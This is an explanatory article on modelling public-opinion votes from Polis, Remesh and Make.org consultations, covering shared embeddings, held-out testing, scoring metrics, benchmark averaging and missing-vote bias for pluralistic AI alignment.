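# Learning shared representations of public opinion to align AI systems with collective preferences, and testing them on held-out votes and rankings

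## What is a shared representation of public opinion?

A shared representation of public opinion is a mathematical space in which every person and every short statement of opinion has a position. People tend to approve the statements near them, so a system that has these positions can estimate how someone would vote on a statement they have never read. Political scientists have long drawn similar maps of legislatures. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) relates its method to one of these, DW-NOMINATE, which places legislators by their voting records. Online consultations are harder to map because participants write the statements as well as vote on them, and together they write far more than anyone can read.

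### Statements, votes and empty cells

Polis is an open-source web application for such consultations. It began in 2012 and has been used by governments in Taiwan, Finland, the Netherlands and elsewhere. An organiser opens a conversation with a question and some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements for others to vote on and leave at any time, but they cannot reply to anyone. Polis uses the votes to draw a two-dimensional map showing opinion groups, which are sets of participants who vote similarly.

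On Remesh, a commercial platform, a moderator asks an open question, each participant writes one answer, and everyone then votes on other people's answers. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of vote: whether the participant agrees with an answer, and which of two answers the participant prefers. The software requests both kinds in equal numbers and at random. A round in a live session lasts only a few minutes, and nobody can read several hundred answers in that time, so Remesh trains a model on the votes cast and uses it to predict the missing ones.

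Both platforms produce a vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Polis codes an agree vote as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. A cell stays empty when the participant never voted on the statement, and most cells are empty. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, gathered fourteen consultations from Polis, Remesh and the French platform Make.org. Dividing the number of votes by the number of cells gives the share that participants filled:

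| Consultation | Platform | Participants | Statements | Votes | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German tax debate | Make.org | 1,050 | 25 | 16,204 | 62% |
| Bowling Green, Kentucky | Polis | 2,031 | 896 | 226,136 | 12% |
| March On | Polis | 6,289 | 2,160 | 536,923 | 4% |
| US campus protests | Remesh | 309 | 1,020 | 6,066 | 1.9% |
| Future of Europe | Make.org | 54,421 | 4,366 | 892,273 | 0.4% |

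Recruiting more people does not solve the problem of missing votes, because new participants add new statements and each person still spends about the same amount of time. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that a typical first visit lasts about four minutes. Conversations with 10% more statements had only about 2% more votes per participant. The median participant voted on 93% of the available statements where organisers let few new ones through, but on only 15% in open-ended conversations, although the number of votes cast was not very different. The experiments in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) allow each participant 20 votes, which is enough to cover 65% of a conversation with 31 statements but about 1% of one with 1,719.

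The blanks are also not a random sample of the cells, because Polis gives priority to statements that are new, that separate the opinion groups, or that have already drawn agreement. Gelauff calculates that a statement with ten agree votes gets 121 times the priority of one with ten disagree votes, if the two separate the groups equally well. (Polis chose statements uniformly before 2018 and, because of a bug, again from March 2025 to July 2026.) Under the weighted rule, an unpopular statement gets fewer votes, so there is less evidence about who its few supporters are.

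### Filling a blank

Vote prediction means estimating a vote that a participant has not cast. The crudest method predicts the average vote on the statement for everyone and ignores each participant's other votes. A shared space uses those other votes to make the prediction.

Suppose five people are voting on how an AI assistant should handle medical questions. Put them on a line from −1, for a very cautious assistant, to 1, for a very free one. Four statements go on the same line:

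- A, at −0.9: the assistant should refuse medical questions.
- B, at −0.3: it should give general information and send people to a doctor.
- C, at 0.4: it should suggest likely diagnoses.
- D, at 0.8: it should recommend treatments and doses.

The five have cast twelve of the twenty possible votes:

| Participant | Position | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.8 | agree | | disagree | |
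| Ben | −0.4 | agree | agree | | disagree |
| Chloe | 0.1 | disagree | agree | | disagree |
| Dev | 0.5 | | disagree | agree | |
| Eva | 0.9 | disagree | | | agree |

An embedding is a list of numbers that gives a person or a text a position in a space, and a participant's embedding is called a person vector. In this example, each embedding has only one number. All twelve votes fit the rule that participants agree with statements less than 0.6 away from them and disagree with the rest. Chloe has not voted on C, which is 0.3 from her, so the rule predicts that she will agree with it. Ben is 0.8 from C, so the rule predicts that he will disagree.

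Chloe would most like a statement placed exactly at her own position, called her ideal point, and her approval falls with distance from it. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) defines a participant's liking for a statement as minus the squared distance between the two, so a model can rank statements as well as sort them into yes and no. One simple formula for turning the squared distance *d*² into a probability of agreement is 1 / (1 + e^(−5(0.36 − *d*²))), where 0.36 is the square of the cut-off and 5 is an arbitrary choice of how sharply approval drops. It gives Chloe a 79% chance of agreeing with C and Ben a 20% chance.

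The example assumes that the positions are known. A real system has to estimate them from the votes, the text of the statements, or both, and with only a few votes its estimates can be wrong. Even if the positions of the four statements were known, Chloe's three votes would fit any position between −0.3 and 0.2. She would agree with C in four fifths of that range and disagree in the rest.

### Why one line is not enough

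Statement E is that the company may keep these conversations to improve its product. Ana, Chloe and Eva agree with it, and Ben and Dev disagree. No position for E on the line can reproduce these votes, because any point close enough to both Ana and Eva is also close enough to Ben and Dev, who stand between them. The privacy question divides the five people along a different line from the question about medical caution.

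Adding a second number for each person solves the problem. Ana, Chloe and Eva get 0.7 on a privacy axis, and Ben and Dev get −0.7. The first four statements are at 0 on that axis, and statement E is at 0.05 on the old axis and 0.7 on the new one. Everyone is now further from statements A to D, so the cut-off has to rise from 0.6 to about 0.92. With the new cut-off, all the earlier votes still fit and the earlier predictions don't change. Statement E is within 0.85 of its three supporters and about 1.47 from Ben and Dev.

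With two or more dimensions, it is also useful to compare the directions of embeddings using cosine similarity, which ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. Chloe, at (0.1, 0.7), has a cosine similarity of 0.72 with Eva and −0.72 with Dev, although Dev is closer to her on medical caution alone. Cosine similarity does not depend on how far a point is from the centre. On the original line, Chloe and Eva would have had a cosine similarity of 1, because both are to the right of zero. Many text models produce embeddings of length 1, and for these, cosine similarity and distance rank statements in the same order.

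The number of dimensions a consultation needs is a matter of judgement. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, starts from a space with one dimension for each issue that participants vote on. For the median conversation in Gelauff's collection, that would mean 128 dimensions, and someone who has voted 30 times cannot have a known position on all of them. Compression to fewer dimensions works because people who agree on one statement often agree on several others, but it discards opinions that don't follow these patterns. Grossi treats finding a two-dimensional map that represents participants' attitudes fairly as an open problem. The worked example suggests why fairness is a concern, since a map with only the first axis would describe Ben's views on medicine well but lose his objection to the company keeping his conversations.

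### What AI developers could do with it

The standard way to fit a language model to human preferences keeps very little of this structure. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns from their choices to score each answer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) objects that a single score blurs conflicting views together and that the training then amplifies the majority's side. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) makes the same objection. In the example, the average of the five positions on medical caution is 0.06, which is almost exactly Chloe's position. A developer who had only the average would not know that Ana and Eva hold different positions.

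Percentages for each statement are better than an average, but unlike a vote matrix, they don't record who voted for what. If the distance rule fills the blanks, three of the five people approve B and three approve C. Only Chloe approves both, but the percentages would be the same if the same three people approved both. Halpern and colleagues face a similar problem because their method doesn't use the identities of the people who compared the answers. They point out that infinitely many different populations could have produced the same percentages.

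A shared representation can also reduce the number of questions people need to answer. Nobody can ask every person about every view that bears on an AI system's decisions, so Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, try to approximate all those opinions from as few responses as possible. Asking everyone is especially hard for a chatbot, because it writes a new answer to every request and each answer would need its own column of opinions.

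Developers and researchers have so far mostly asked the public about general rules. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the models' intended behaviour, and changed the document in some places where the two differed. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) used Remesh to draft guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each set took two weeks, about $10,000 and more than 1,500 participants, and won between 75% and 81% support from the US public. The researchers identified points of consensus from approval rates in Remesh's filled-in matrix, which included predicted votes. A model that could place new text in the same space might extend the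 method from a page of guidelines to individual answers.

It is less clear whether people want something to stand in for them. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a different kind of substitute, AI agents that deliberate on a person's behalf. The 746 participants preferred the agents to giving their input to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part themselves.

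### Predicting a vote, describing a population, choosing an output

The same filled-in matrix can serve three purposes. A platform can use it to predict one person's vote, perhaps to decide which statement to show next. An organiser can use it to describe a population through each statement's approval rate (the share of its votes that are agree votes) and the opinion groups behind that rate. A developer can use it to choose what an AI system says. Researchers most often test the first use, by hiding some real votes from the model and counting how many it predicts correctly. A model that does well on this test may still be unfit for the other two uses.

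This is because errors can pile up in one direction. Lequeu and colleagues give a small example in which a model infers three quarters of the hidden votes correctly but cuts one statement's approval rate from 80% to 40%. A model can also get the approval rate exactly right while getting individual votes wrong. If it swapped Ana's and Eva's votes on C, it would be wrong about two of the five people, but the approval rate would not change. That error wouldn't matter to an organiser who only wanted the approval rate, but it would badly mislead one who wanted to know who objects.

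A correct matrix is not enough to choose an output. Suppose every prediction for the five participants is right, and B and C each have 60% support, B from Ana, Ben and Chloe, and C from Chloe, Dev and Eva. Whether the assistant should suggest diagnoses or send people to a doctor still depends on a rule for combining preferences, and somebody has to choose that rule and be accountable for it. The kind of vote also matters because, as Konya, Turan and colleagues explain, agreement votes do not show which of two acceptable statements a participant prefers, and pairwise choices do not show whether the participant accepts either statement. The assistant could also still get the doses wrong even if statement D won every vote in a consultation.

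Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, distinguish between describing a population and deciding for it. They would use the outputs of Polis and Remesh to help a public see where it agrees and disagrees, and they warn against treating those outputs as binding decisions.

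## How is such a model tested on votes it has not seen?

Researchers test a model by hiding some real votes from it and checking how well it predicts these held-out votes. The meaning of the score depends on which votes they hide. A model that predicts missing votes well in a consultation with many votes may do badly on a new statement that has few or none.

### Choosing what to hide

| What researchers hide | Situation it imitates | What the model can still use |
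|---|---|---|
| Single votes | Filling blanks in a consultation under way | The person's other votes, and other people's votes on the statement |
| Every vote by some participants | A newcomer joins | Other people's votes, and perhaps a text the newcomer wrote |
| Every vote on some statements | Someone submits a new statement, or an AI system drafts one | The person's other votes, and the wording of the statement |
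| Every vote on a topic | A new consultation opens | Wording, and whatever the model learned from other topics |

The last three rows are versions of the cold-start problem, which is how to place a person or statement that has no votes yet.

Lequeu and colleagues hide single votes, dividing each consultation's votes at random into 70% for training, 15% for choosing the model's settings and 15% for the final test. Blair and colleagues divide the participants instead, and their models place each test participant using an anchor, a text the participant wrote. They also test a model trained only on AI-written opinions, without any votes from the test consultations. This comes close to hiding whole topics, but the AI-written opinions cover some 2,000 political and social issues and may well include the same topics as the consultations.

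The model's score depends heavily on which answers are hidden. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) hid answers in three ways, using US General Social Survey data from 68,846 respondents on 3,699 questions, each reduced to two answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their model scored 0.868 when they hid single answers, 0.862 when they hid all answers to a question from a given year but kept those from other years, and 0.701 when they hid the question altogether. The last score is the relevant one for predicting reactions to a new AI-written answer.

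Splitting individual votes at random also tests the model mainly on people who vote a lot. In the Polis conversations that Gelauff analysed, a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session and a tenth cast 136 or more. Hiding 15% of the votes removes about one vote from someone who cast six and about twenty from someone who cast 136. Yet the person who cast six has more missing votes for the model to predict, and fewer known votes to base the predictions on.

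To measure this effect, Lequeu and colleagues gave their models only 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 votes per participant in three consultations. Balanced accuracy, defined below, kept improving as the number of votes rose. Konya, Qiu and colleagues had earlier found no gain beyond five votes per person, but they measured plain accuracy.

A smaller problem is that random splits let a model learn from votes cast after the one it is predicting, which would be impossible on a live platform. This matters little in the General Social Survey, where Kim and Lee's model scored 0.852 on years after a question's last appearance in the training data and 0.868 on years between two appearances. Another problem is that Polis recognises people by a browser cookie. Someone who clears it comes back as a new participant, so even a split by participant can put the same person in both the training and test data.

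### When a related question gives the answer away

Suppose the consultation on medical questions has a statement that the assistant should recommend treatments and doses, and another that it should tell people how much of a medicine to take. If a researcher hides Ana's vote on one but trains the model on her vote on the other, the model can predict the hidden vote just by copying the other one. That is fair when the aim is to fill in missing votes, because a live platform would have the other vote too. But the score would overstate how well the model predicts Ana's votes on statements unlike any she has voted on.

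Polis data probably contain many pairs of near-identical statements. Organisers cannot edit a statement, so to correct a typo they reject the original and submit a new version. Votes on the rejected statement stay in the exported files, so a random split could train on a vote about the original and test on a vote about its replacement. Gelauff compared the statements that organisers added partway through a conversation with those that participants had written. Of the organisers' statements, 9.8% had a near-duplicate among earlier participant statements, but only 0.2% had one among an equal number of later participant statements. The difference suggests that some were corrections, though Gelauff cannot confirm this for any particular pair.

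To measure how much related questions help, Kim and Lee removed whole modules (survey designers' groupings of questions) at a time. The average error in the predicted share of people agreeing rose modestly, from 3.8 to 5.3 percentage points. When they removed the 50 questions most closely correlated with the one on same-sex marriage, the model's score for individual answers fell only slightly. These results may not carry over to a consultation with 50 statements, which might lack the many other clues to a person's outlook that a survey with thousands of questions provides.

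Another check is to measure how well copying alone would predict new answers. In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) built a baseline that compares each possible new answer with the known questions and answers, then picks the one with the closest match in wording. They tested it against three large language models on two surveys, one about automated cars and one about light electric vehicles. The language models usually did better, but on the light-vehicle survey, with only 20% of each person's answers known, none of them clearly beat the baseline. The researchers want such a baseline in every test of this kind, which seems an easy precaution.

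Answers to the automated-car survey may also have leaked into the language models' original training data, because that survey is public. The light-vehicle survey has never been online. When the models were given 20% or 50% of each person's answers, they matched people's answers better on the automated-car survey than on the light-vehicle one. But cars are also more widely studied than light vehicles, so this doesn't prove that the models had memorised anything. The Polis and Remesh files are public too, so the same doubt applies to language models tested on them.

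Anchors can also reveal the answers. In some of the surveys that Blair and colleagues use, participants rated a statement and then explained the rating in writing. When the researchers measured how well a participant's texts predicted a rating, they left out the explanation of that rating.

### Scoring the predictions

Accuracy is the share of held-out votes that the model predicts correctly. If 80 of 100 held-out votes are agree votes, a model that always predicts agree has 80% accuracy without using any information about the voters. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on agree votes and the accuracy on disagree votes. The same model gets all the agree votes right and all the disagree votes wrong, so its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the same as tossing a coin. A more useful model might get 60 of the 80 agree votes and 15 of the 20 disagree votes right. Its accuracy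 is lower, at 75%, but its balanced accuracy is higher, also at 75%.

Votes in real consultations are about this lopsided. Gelauff found that 81.7% of Polis statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. Disagree votes made up 17% of the votes on statements written by participants, compared with 29% on statements the organisers wrote before the consultation opened.

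Both measures require yes-or-no predictions, but most models produce a score, so someone has to choose a cut-off. AUC, which needs no cut-off, is the chance that a randomly chosen agree vote gets a higher score than a randomly chosen disagree vote.

For example, suppose a participant approved two statements, which the model scored 0.82 and 0.71, and rejected three, which it scored 0.75, 0.60 and 0.55. There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one approved and one rejected statement. The approved statement has the higher score in five of them, all except the pair scored 0.71 and 0.75. The participant's AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair is in the right order, which here is 5/6, or about 0.83.

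AUC stands for "area under the curve", and computing that area gives the same answer. The curve plots the share of approved statements above a cut-off (vertical axis) against the share of rejected statements above it (horizontal axis) as the cut-off falls from 1 to 0. At 0.82 the curve rises to 1/2. At 0.75 it moves right by 1/3, which adds an area of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. At 0.71 it rises to 1, and the last two rejected statements then add 1/3 each. The total is 1/6 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 5/6.

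AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether they are accurate as probabilities. Halving all five scores would leave the AUC at 5/6, but with a cut-off of 0.5, the model would then predict that this participant rejects everything.

Triplet accuracy counts the same pairs. A triplet consists of an anchor, a statement the participant preferred and one the participant liked less, and the model is right if it scores the preferred statement higher. With yes-or-no votes, one anchor and no tied scores, a participant's triplet accuracy equals that participant's AUC. An AUC computed on everyone's votes pooled together also compares one participant's agree votes with another's disagree votes. A model can therefore order each person's statements perfectly and still have a poor pooled AUC if its scores are generally higher for some people than for others.

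When a survey asks for ratings instead of votes, triplets come from every pair of statements that a participant rated differently, so a pair rated 6 and 5 counts as much as a pair rated 6 and 0. Rank correlation takes more of the order into account. The usual version, Spearman's, replaces ratings and scores with their ranks and, when there are no ties, equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of statements and *d* is the difference between a statement's two ranks. If a participant rates four statements 6, 4, 3 and 1, and the model scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, the middle two are swapped, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Reversing the order would give −1.

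A model can score high on any of these measures by learning how popular each statement is and nothing about individual people. If nine of ten people approve one statement and one of ten approves another, predicting the majority's vote on each gives 90% accuracy and 90% balanced accuracy without any information about who is voting. These predictions also rank the two statements correctly for everyone who approves only the popular one. A fair test therefore measures how much a model improves on a baseline that predicts each statement's average vote.

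### The public test data

Most of the public test data come from four sources, which differ in nearly everything that affects a score. The smallest datasets come from research on generative social choice, in which a language model writes a few statements meant to represent a population. Blair and colleagues use three surveys from this research, two on abortion and one on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. In each survey, 100 participants wrote about their views and rated between 5 and 10 AI-written statements on a scale from 0 to 6. In the two abortion surveys, every participant rated every statement.

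Remesh's polarized issues data consist of three sets, on campus protests, US foreign intervention and the right to assemble. About 300 people took part in each, casting 15 to 25 agree-or-disagree votes each on average. Two of the sets also record attributes such as age, gender and politics, so researchers can check whether a model serves some groups worse than others.

The Polis open data include both real consultations and demonstrations. According to *Data exports from "open data" Polis conversations*, residents of Bowling Green were asked what mattered to them, and a conversation in Taiwan contributed to the regulation of Uber. The conversation about a $15 minimum wage in Seattle was a demo of the software.

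Lequeu and colleagues added four consultations from Make.org, on taxation, healthcare, foreign digital interference and the future of Europe. The four consultations have about 90,000 participants and 1.2 million votes in total. The one on Europe includes all 22 languages in the collection and supplies 72% of the collection's votes. The typical Make.org participant is less active than the typical Polis participant. The healthcare consultation averages nine votes per person, compared with 111 in the Bowling Green consultation on Polis.

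The 119 Polis conversations that Gelauff studied are better suited to studying how votes come about than to ranking models. He searched the web for exported data, found 271 usable conversations, and kept the 119 with at least 100 voters and a clear period of voting. These contain 6.5 million votes on 43,542 statements. They are not a random sample of Polis use. One German political movement accounts for almost a third of the votes, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of the conversations.

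### What an average counts

Blair and colleagues combine eleven of the public datasets into a benchmark of 1.46 million triplets:

| Dataset | Participants | Statements | Triplets | Test participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion survey 1 | 100 | 5 | 846 | 30 |
| Abortion survey 2 | 100 | 10 | 3,513 | 30 |
| Chatbot survey | 100 | 6 | 1,104 | 30 |
| Remesh, campus protests | 298 | 1,011 | 21,989 | 90 |
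| Remesh, foreign intervention | 289 | 764 | 12,428 | 87 |
| Remesh, right to assemble | 295 | 1,274 | 28,340 | 89 |
| Polis, Seattle | 13 | 29 | 1,103 | 4 |
| Polis, Bowling Green | 222 | 607 | 1,363,191 | 67 |
| Polis, Brexit | 11 | 50 | 2,468 | 4 |
| Polis, Canadian electoral reform | 19 | 151 | 19,366 | 6 |
| Polis, universal basic income | 15 | 51 | 4,643 | 5 |

Bowling Green supplies 93% of the triplets because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of votes. Someone with 10 agree votes and 10 disagree votes yields 100 pairs, while someone with 100 of each yields 10,000. Someone who agreed with everything yields no pairs and so drops out.

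The Polis sets are small because the benchmark requires anchors and so includes only people who wrote at least one statement and voted on at least five by others. This leaves 222 of the roughly 2,000 participants in Bowling Green and 13 of more than 300 in Seattle. In Gelauff's conversations, only about 16% of participants wrote anything. The benchmark therefore measures how well models predict the more vocal participants, who may be easier or harder to predict than the rest.

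The test result can be averaged over triplets, participants or datasets. An average over triplets would depend almost entirely on Bowling Green, and within Bowling Green mostly on the people who cast the most votes. An average over participants gives each of the 442 test participants the same weight, so the four smallest Polis sets, with 19 people in total, contribute 4% of the result. An average over datasets gives each dataset the same weight, so those 19 people contribute 36%, and one person in the Seattle set counts 17 times as much as one in Bowling Green.

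Blair and colleagues calculate their headline figures by averaging over the triplets within each dataset and then over the eleven datasets. By that measure, extra training on preferences improved their text model by 3.4 percentage points. Averaged over participants instead, the gain was 2.0 points. In the Bowling Green dataset, the gain was 7.5 points by triplet but 0.7 by participant, which suggests that most of the improvement there came from a few prolific voters. In the universal basic income dataset, a loss of 7.3 points by triplet became a gain of 3.0 by participant, but with only five test participants, neither figure is strong evidence.

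Counting triplets also overstates the certainty of the results, because triplets from the same person are not independent observations. The gain was statistically significant in ten of the eleven datasets when the researchers tested triplets, but in only five when they tested participants. Seattle and Brexit could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold in the second test because they had only four participants each. With four participants, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test used there cannot give a p-value below 0.125, even if all four show a gain.

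A platform that wants to treat its users equally should average over participants. A developer who wants to know whether a method works in many settings should average over datasets, ideally ones with more than a handful of people each. It is harder to think of a use for averaging over triplets.

### Votes that nobody had the chance to cast

Testing on a random split assumes that the missing votes resemble the recorded ones. Statisticians call votes "missing completely at random" when the blanks are a random sample of all cells in the matrix, and "missing at random" when the chance of a blank depends only on recorded data, such as earlier votes. Votes are "missing not at random" when that chance depends on the missing vote itself, for example because people leave when they see statements they dislike.

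The way Polis chooses the next statement rules out the simplest assumption. Gelauff took the formula from its source code:

priority = [(1 − *p*) × (*E* + 1) × *a* × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

Here *S* is the number of responses so far and *E* measures how strongly the statement separates the opinion groups. The pass rate *p* is (passes + 1) / (*S* + 2), and the agree rate *a* is (agrees + 1) / (*S* + 2). If the first three people agree with a statement, *p* is 1/5 and *a* is 4/5. If they all pass, *p* is 4/5 and *a* is 1/5. If *E* is the same for both statements, the one with three passes has 1/256 the priority of the one with three agree votes, so it may rarely be shown again, whatever later participants would have thought of it.

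Unpopular statements therefore account for few of the test votes but many of the blanks. Suppose a model correctly predicts 85% of votes on popular statements and 65% on unpopular ones. If popular statements make up 80% of the recorded votes but 30% of the blanks, the model scores 81% in the test but gets 71% of the blanks right.

A researcher could in principle correct for this by giving more weight to test votes on rarely shown statements, because the formula uses only recorded votes and so the blanks it creates are missing at random in the technical sense. But the exports don't record which statements each participant saw, and the formula doesn't explain why a person stopped voting. Votes from the months when a bug made Polis choose statements uniformly may offer a cleaner test, if researchers can establish which conversations the bug affected.

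Kim and Lee simulated all three kinds of missing data in their survey, and their model outperformed two standard methods in each. This offers some reassurance about which method to choose, but a Polis organiser can't use it to estimate how far a test score overstates accuracy on the missing votes.

The safest test data are complete, with a real vote from every participant on every statement. Remesh fills the blanks in its vote matrix with predictions, so a model tested against those predictions is partly scored on how well it imitates another model. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, used Remesh data to compare ways of choosing representative opinions, and worried that their results depended on the predicted votes. They repeated the experiment with data from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements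 for small groups, and kept only groups of exactly five people, for which every vote was real. Complete matrices have to be small, however, because nobody can vote on a thousand statements.

### What a recorded vote means

Even real votes need interpretation, and passes are the most common difficulty. Gelauff found that in a first session on Polis, the median participant passes on 9.5% of statements, and one in ten passes on nearly half. A pass might mean that the person is unsure, doesn't care or doesn't understand the statement. Lequeu and colleagues discard passes, partly because Remesh has no equivalent. Hafid and colleagues count a neutral answer as not approving. If 50 people agree with a statement, 20 disagree and 30 pass, its approval rate is 71% if passes are discarded and 50% if they count as not approving.

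Discarding passes also makes the test easier than the real task. A model given only agree and disagree votes will predict one or the other for every blank, including those where the person would have passed. Passes can even become indistinguishable from blanks. The Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix*, a guide from the organisation behind Polis, plots every vote in Bowling Green and uses yellow for both passes and statements the participant did not see.

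When a participant submits a statement, Polis records an agree vote for them without asking. In August 2026, Gelauff checked the assumption that authors agree with their own statements by predicting each author's view from their earlier votes. For each earlier statement, he looked at whether other people tended to vote the same way on it as on the author's new statement. He could make a prediction for 6,980 of 14,105 submitted statements, and for 1,289 of those 6,980 (18.5%), he predicted that the author would disagree.

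The predictions are rough and no real vote exists to check them against, so they don't establish that 18.5% of authors oppose what they write. Gelauff also applied the method to the next statement by someone else that each author voted on. Predicted support was higher for authors' own statements, but only by 0.078 on average (95% interval 0.052 to 0.107). So authors seem to favour their own statements, but less than an automatic agree vote implies. Some people may submit a view to see how others react, or to put the other side's case.

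These automatic votes make up at most about one in 150 votes in Gelauff's data, so they can barely affect overall accuracy. They matter more for a new statement that has only three votes, one of them automatic. The assumption behind them matters most in tests that use anchors, because there the participant's own statement is the model's main evidence of what that person believes. If the participant was only presenting the other side's argument, that evidence is misleading, and the test counts the resulting wrong predictions as the model's errors.

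## How can people and statements be placed from votes alone?

A model can place people and statements on a map from votes alone, without using the statements' text. Two people who vote alike on many statements probably belong near each other, and so do two statements with the same supporters. Because the method doesn't depend on language, Polis worked in Traditional Chinese without any changes, and Small and colleagues point out that the same method could handle votes on pictures or sound. The hard part is deciding how to treat missing votes.

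### Ideal points in legislatures

Political scientists first studied this problem using data with few missing votes. *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1983) places legislators and the two possible outcomes of each vote on one line. A legislator's liking for an outcome, *u*, falls with the squared distance between them, following a bell-shaped curve, so it changes little when the two are very close or very far apart and most in between. The probability of a yes vote is e^*u*(yes) / (e^*u*(yes) + e^*u*(no)), or 1 / (1 + e^−(*u*(yes) − *u*(no))). This is the logistic function, or sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability.

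Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, use a simpler measure of liking, minus the squared distance. If the legislator is at *x*, the bill at *b* and the outcome if the bill fails at *q*, the difference in liking is:

(*x* − *q*)² − (*x* − *b*)² = 2(*b* − *q*)*x* + *q*² − *b*²

The *x*² terms cancel, leaving a slope times the legislator's position plus a constant. Educational testers use the same equation, with *x* as a student's ability. The slope then measures how well a question separates strong students from weak ones, and the constant reflects its difficulty. (Clinton and colleagues mainly use a normal curve to turn the result into a probability, but the logistic function also works.)

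Suppose a legislature votes on statement B from the medical consultation, that the assistant should give general information and send people to a doctor. B is at −0.3, and the outcome if it fails is at 0.7. The formula gives 0.4 − 2*x*, so Ana, at −0.8, has an 88% chance of voting yes, Chloe 55% and Dev 35%. Someone at −1 has a 92% chance. In the consultation, the distance rule predicted that such a person would reject B, because B is 0.7 away and the cut-off was 0.6. The predictions differ because a legislator chooses the nearer of two outcomes, while a participant judges one statement alone and can reject it for going too far in either direction.

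Poole and Rosenthal point out that the method needs some voting errors. If every legislator always chose the nearer outcome, we could recover only the midpoint between the two outcomes (0.2 here) from the votes. Outcomes at 0.1 and 0.3 would split the legislature the same way. With errors, Ana's chance of voting yes would be only 60% for that closer pair, so the amount of error shows how far apart the outcomes are.

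Clinton and colleagues fitted a one-dimensional model to 444,326 votes in the US House of Representatives and classified 89.9% of them correctly. They measured this accuracy on the same votes they used to fit the model, not on held-out votes. Legislatures also supply far more votes for each number the model has to estimate. With 100 senators and 534 roll calls, it has to estimate 1,168 numbers from up to 53,400 votes, or about 46 votes per number, whereas it would have 2.6 votes per number for the Remesh consultation on campus protests.

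### Polis, step by step

Polis fills each blank with the average of the recorded votes on that statement. It then uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which the rows of the matrix differ most, and the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most. These two directions become the axes of the map.

The twelve votes in the medical consultation are too few for Polis, which needs dozens of people and drops anyone with fewer than seven votes, but they show how the arithmetic works. Statement A has two agree votes and two disagree votes, so its average is 0, and that value fills Dev's blank. Statement B has two agree votes and one disagree vote, so Ana's and Eva's blanks are filled with its average of 1/3. The analysis then subtracts each statement's average from its column, which turns every filled blank into 0. On the first axis, it gives A a weight of 0.734,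 B 0.333, C −0.352 and D −0.476. Ana agreed with A and disagreed with C, so her position is 0.734 + 0.352, or about 1.09.

| Participant | Votes cast | Position on first axis | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| Ben | 3 | 1.27 | 1.47 |
| Chloe | 3 | −0.19 | −0.22 |
| Dev | 2 | −0.80 | −1.13 |
| Eva | 2 | −1.37 | −1.94 |

Before correction, Ana is nearer the centre than Ben, even though she wants a more cautious assistant. This is because she has more blanks, and a blank adds nothing to her position. The centre of an uncorrected map therefore contains both people with moderate views and people who left early.

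Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's position by √(*C* / *C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number that person voted on. For Ana this is √(4/2), or about 1.41. The correction puts all five people in the right order, although the scale now runs from free to cautious. Real votes are noisier, and the multiplier can be large. Someone who cast seven votes in the March On consultation, which had 2,160 statements, would have a multiplier of 17.6, which would also magnify any error in those votes. Small and colleagues call the correction "somewhat ad hoc". They suspect it pushes people out too far early on, because Polis tends to start with statements that separate people strongly.

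Polis finds opinion groups with k-means clustering, which assigns each person to the nearest of *K* centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. Polis tries every *K* from 2 to 5 and picks the one with the highest silhouette coefficient, a measure of how much closer people are to their own group than to the others. A new *K* must score highest four times in a row before the display changes. Because *K* is never 1, Polis shows at least two groups even when a population has no real division.

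Polis then looks for statements that represent each group. It estimates the share of a group that agrees with a statement using the agree-rate formula from its priority rule, (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes), so that a single agree vote doesn't produce an estimate of 100%. If 30 of 40 voters in a group agree, the estimate is 31/42, or 74%. If 12 of 60 voters outside the group agree, the estimate for them is 13/62, or 21%. The ratio of the two estimates is 3.5. Polis ranks statements by this ratio multiplied by a measure of statistical confidence.

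To find common ground, Polis multiplies a statement's estimated agreement rates across all the groups. A statement with 60% agreement in each of two groups scores 0.36. A statement with 95% agreement in a group containing four fifths of the participants and 20% in the other scores only 0.19, although 80% of participants agree with it overall. This method protects small groups, but only if the clustering has identified them.

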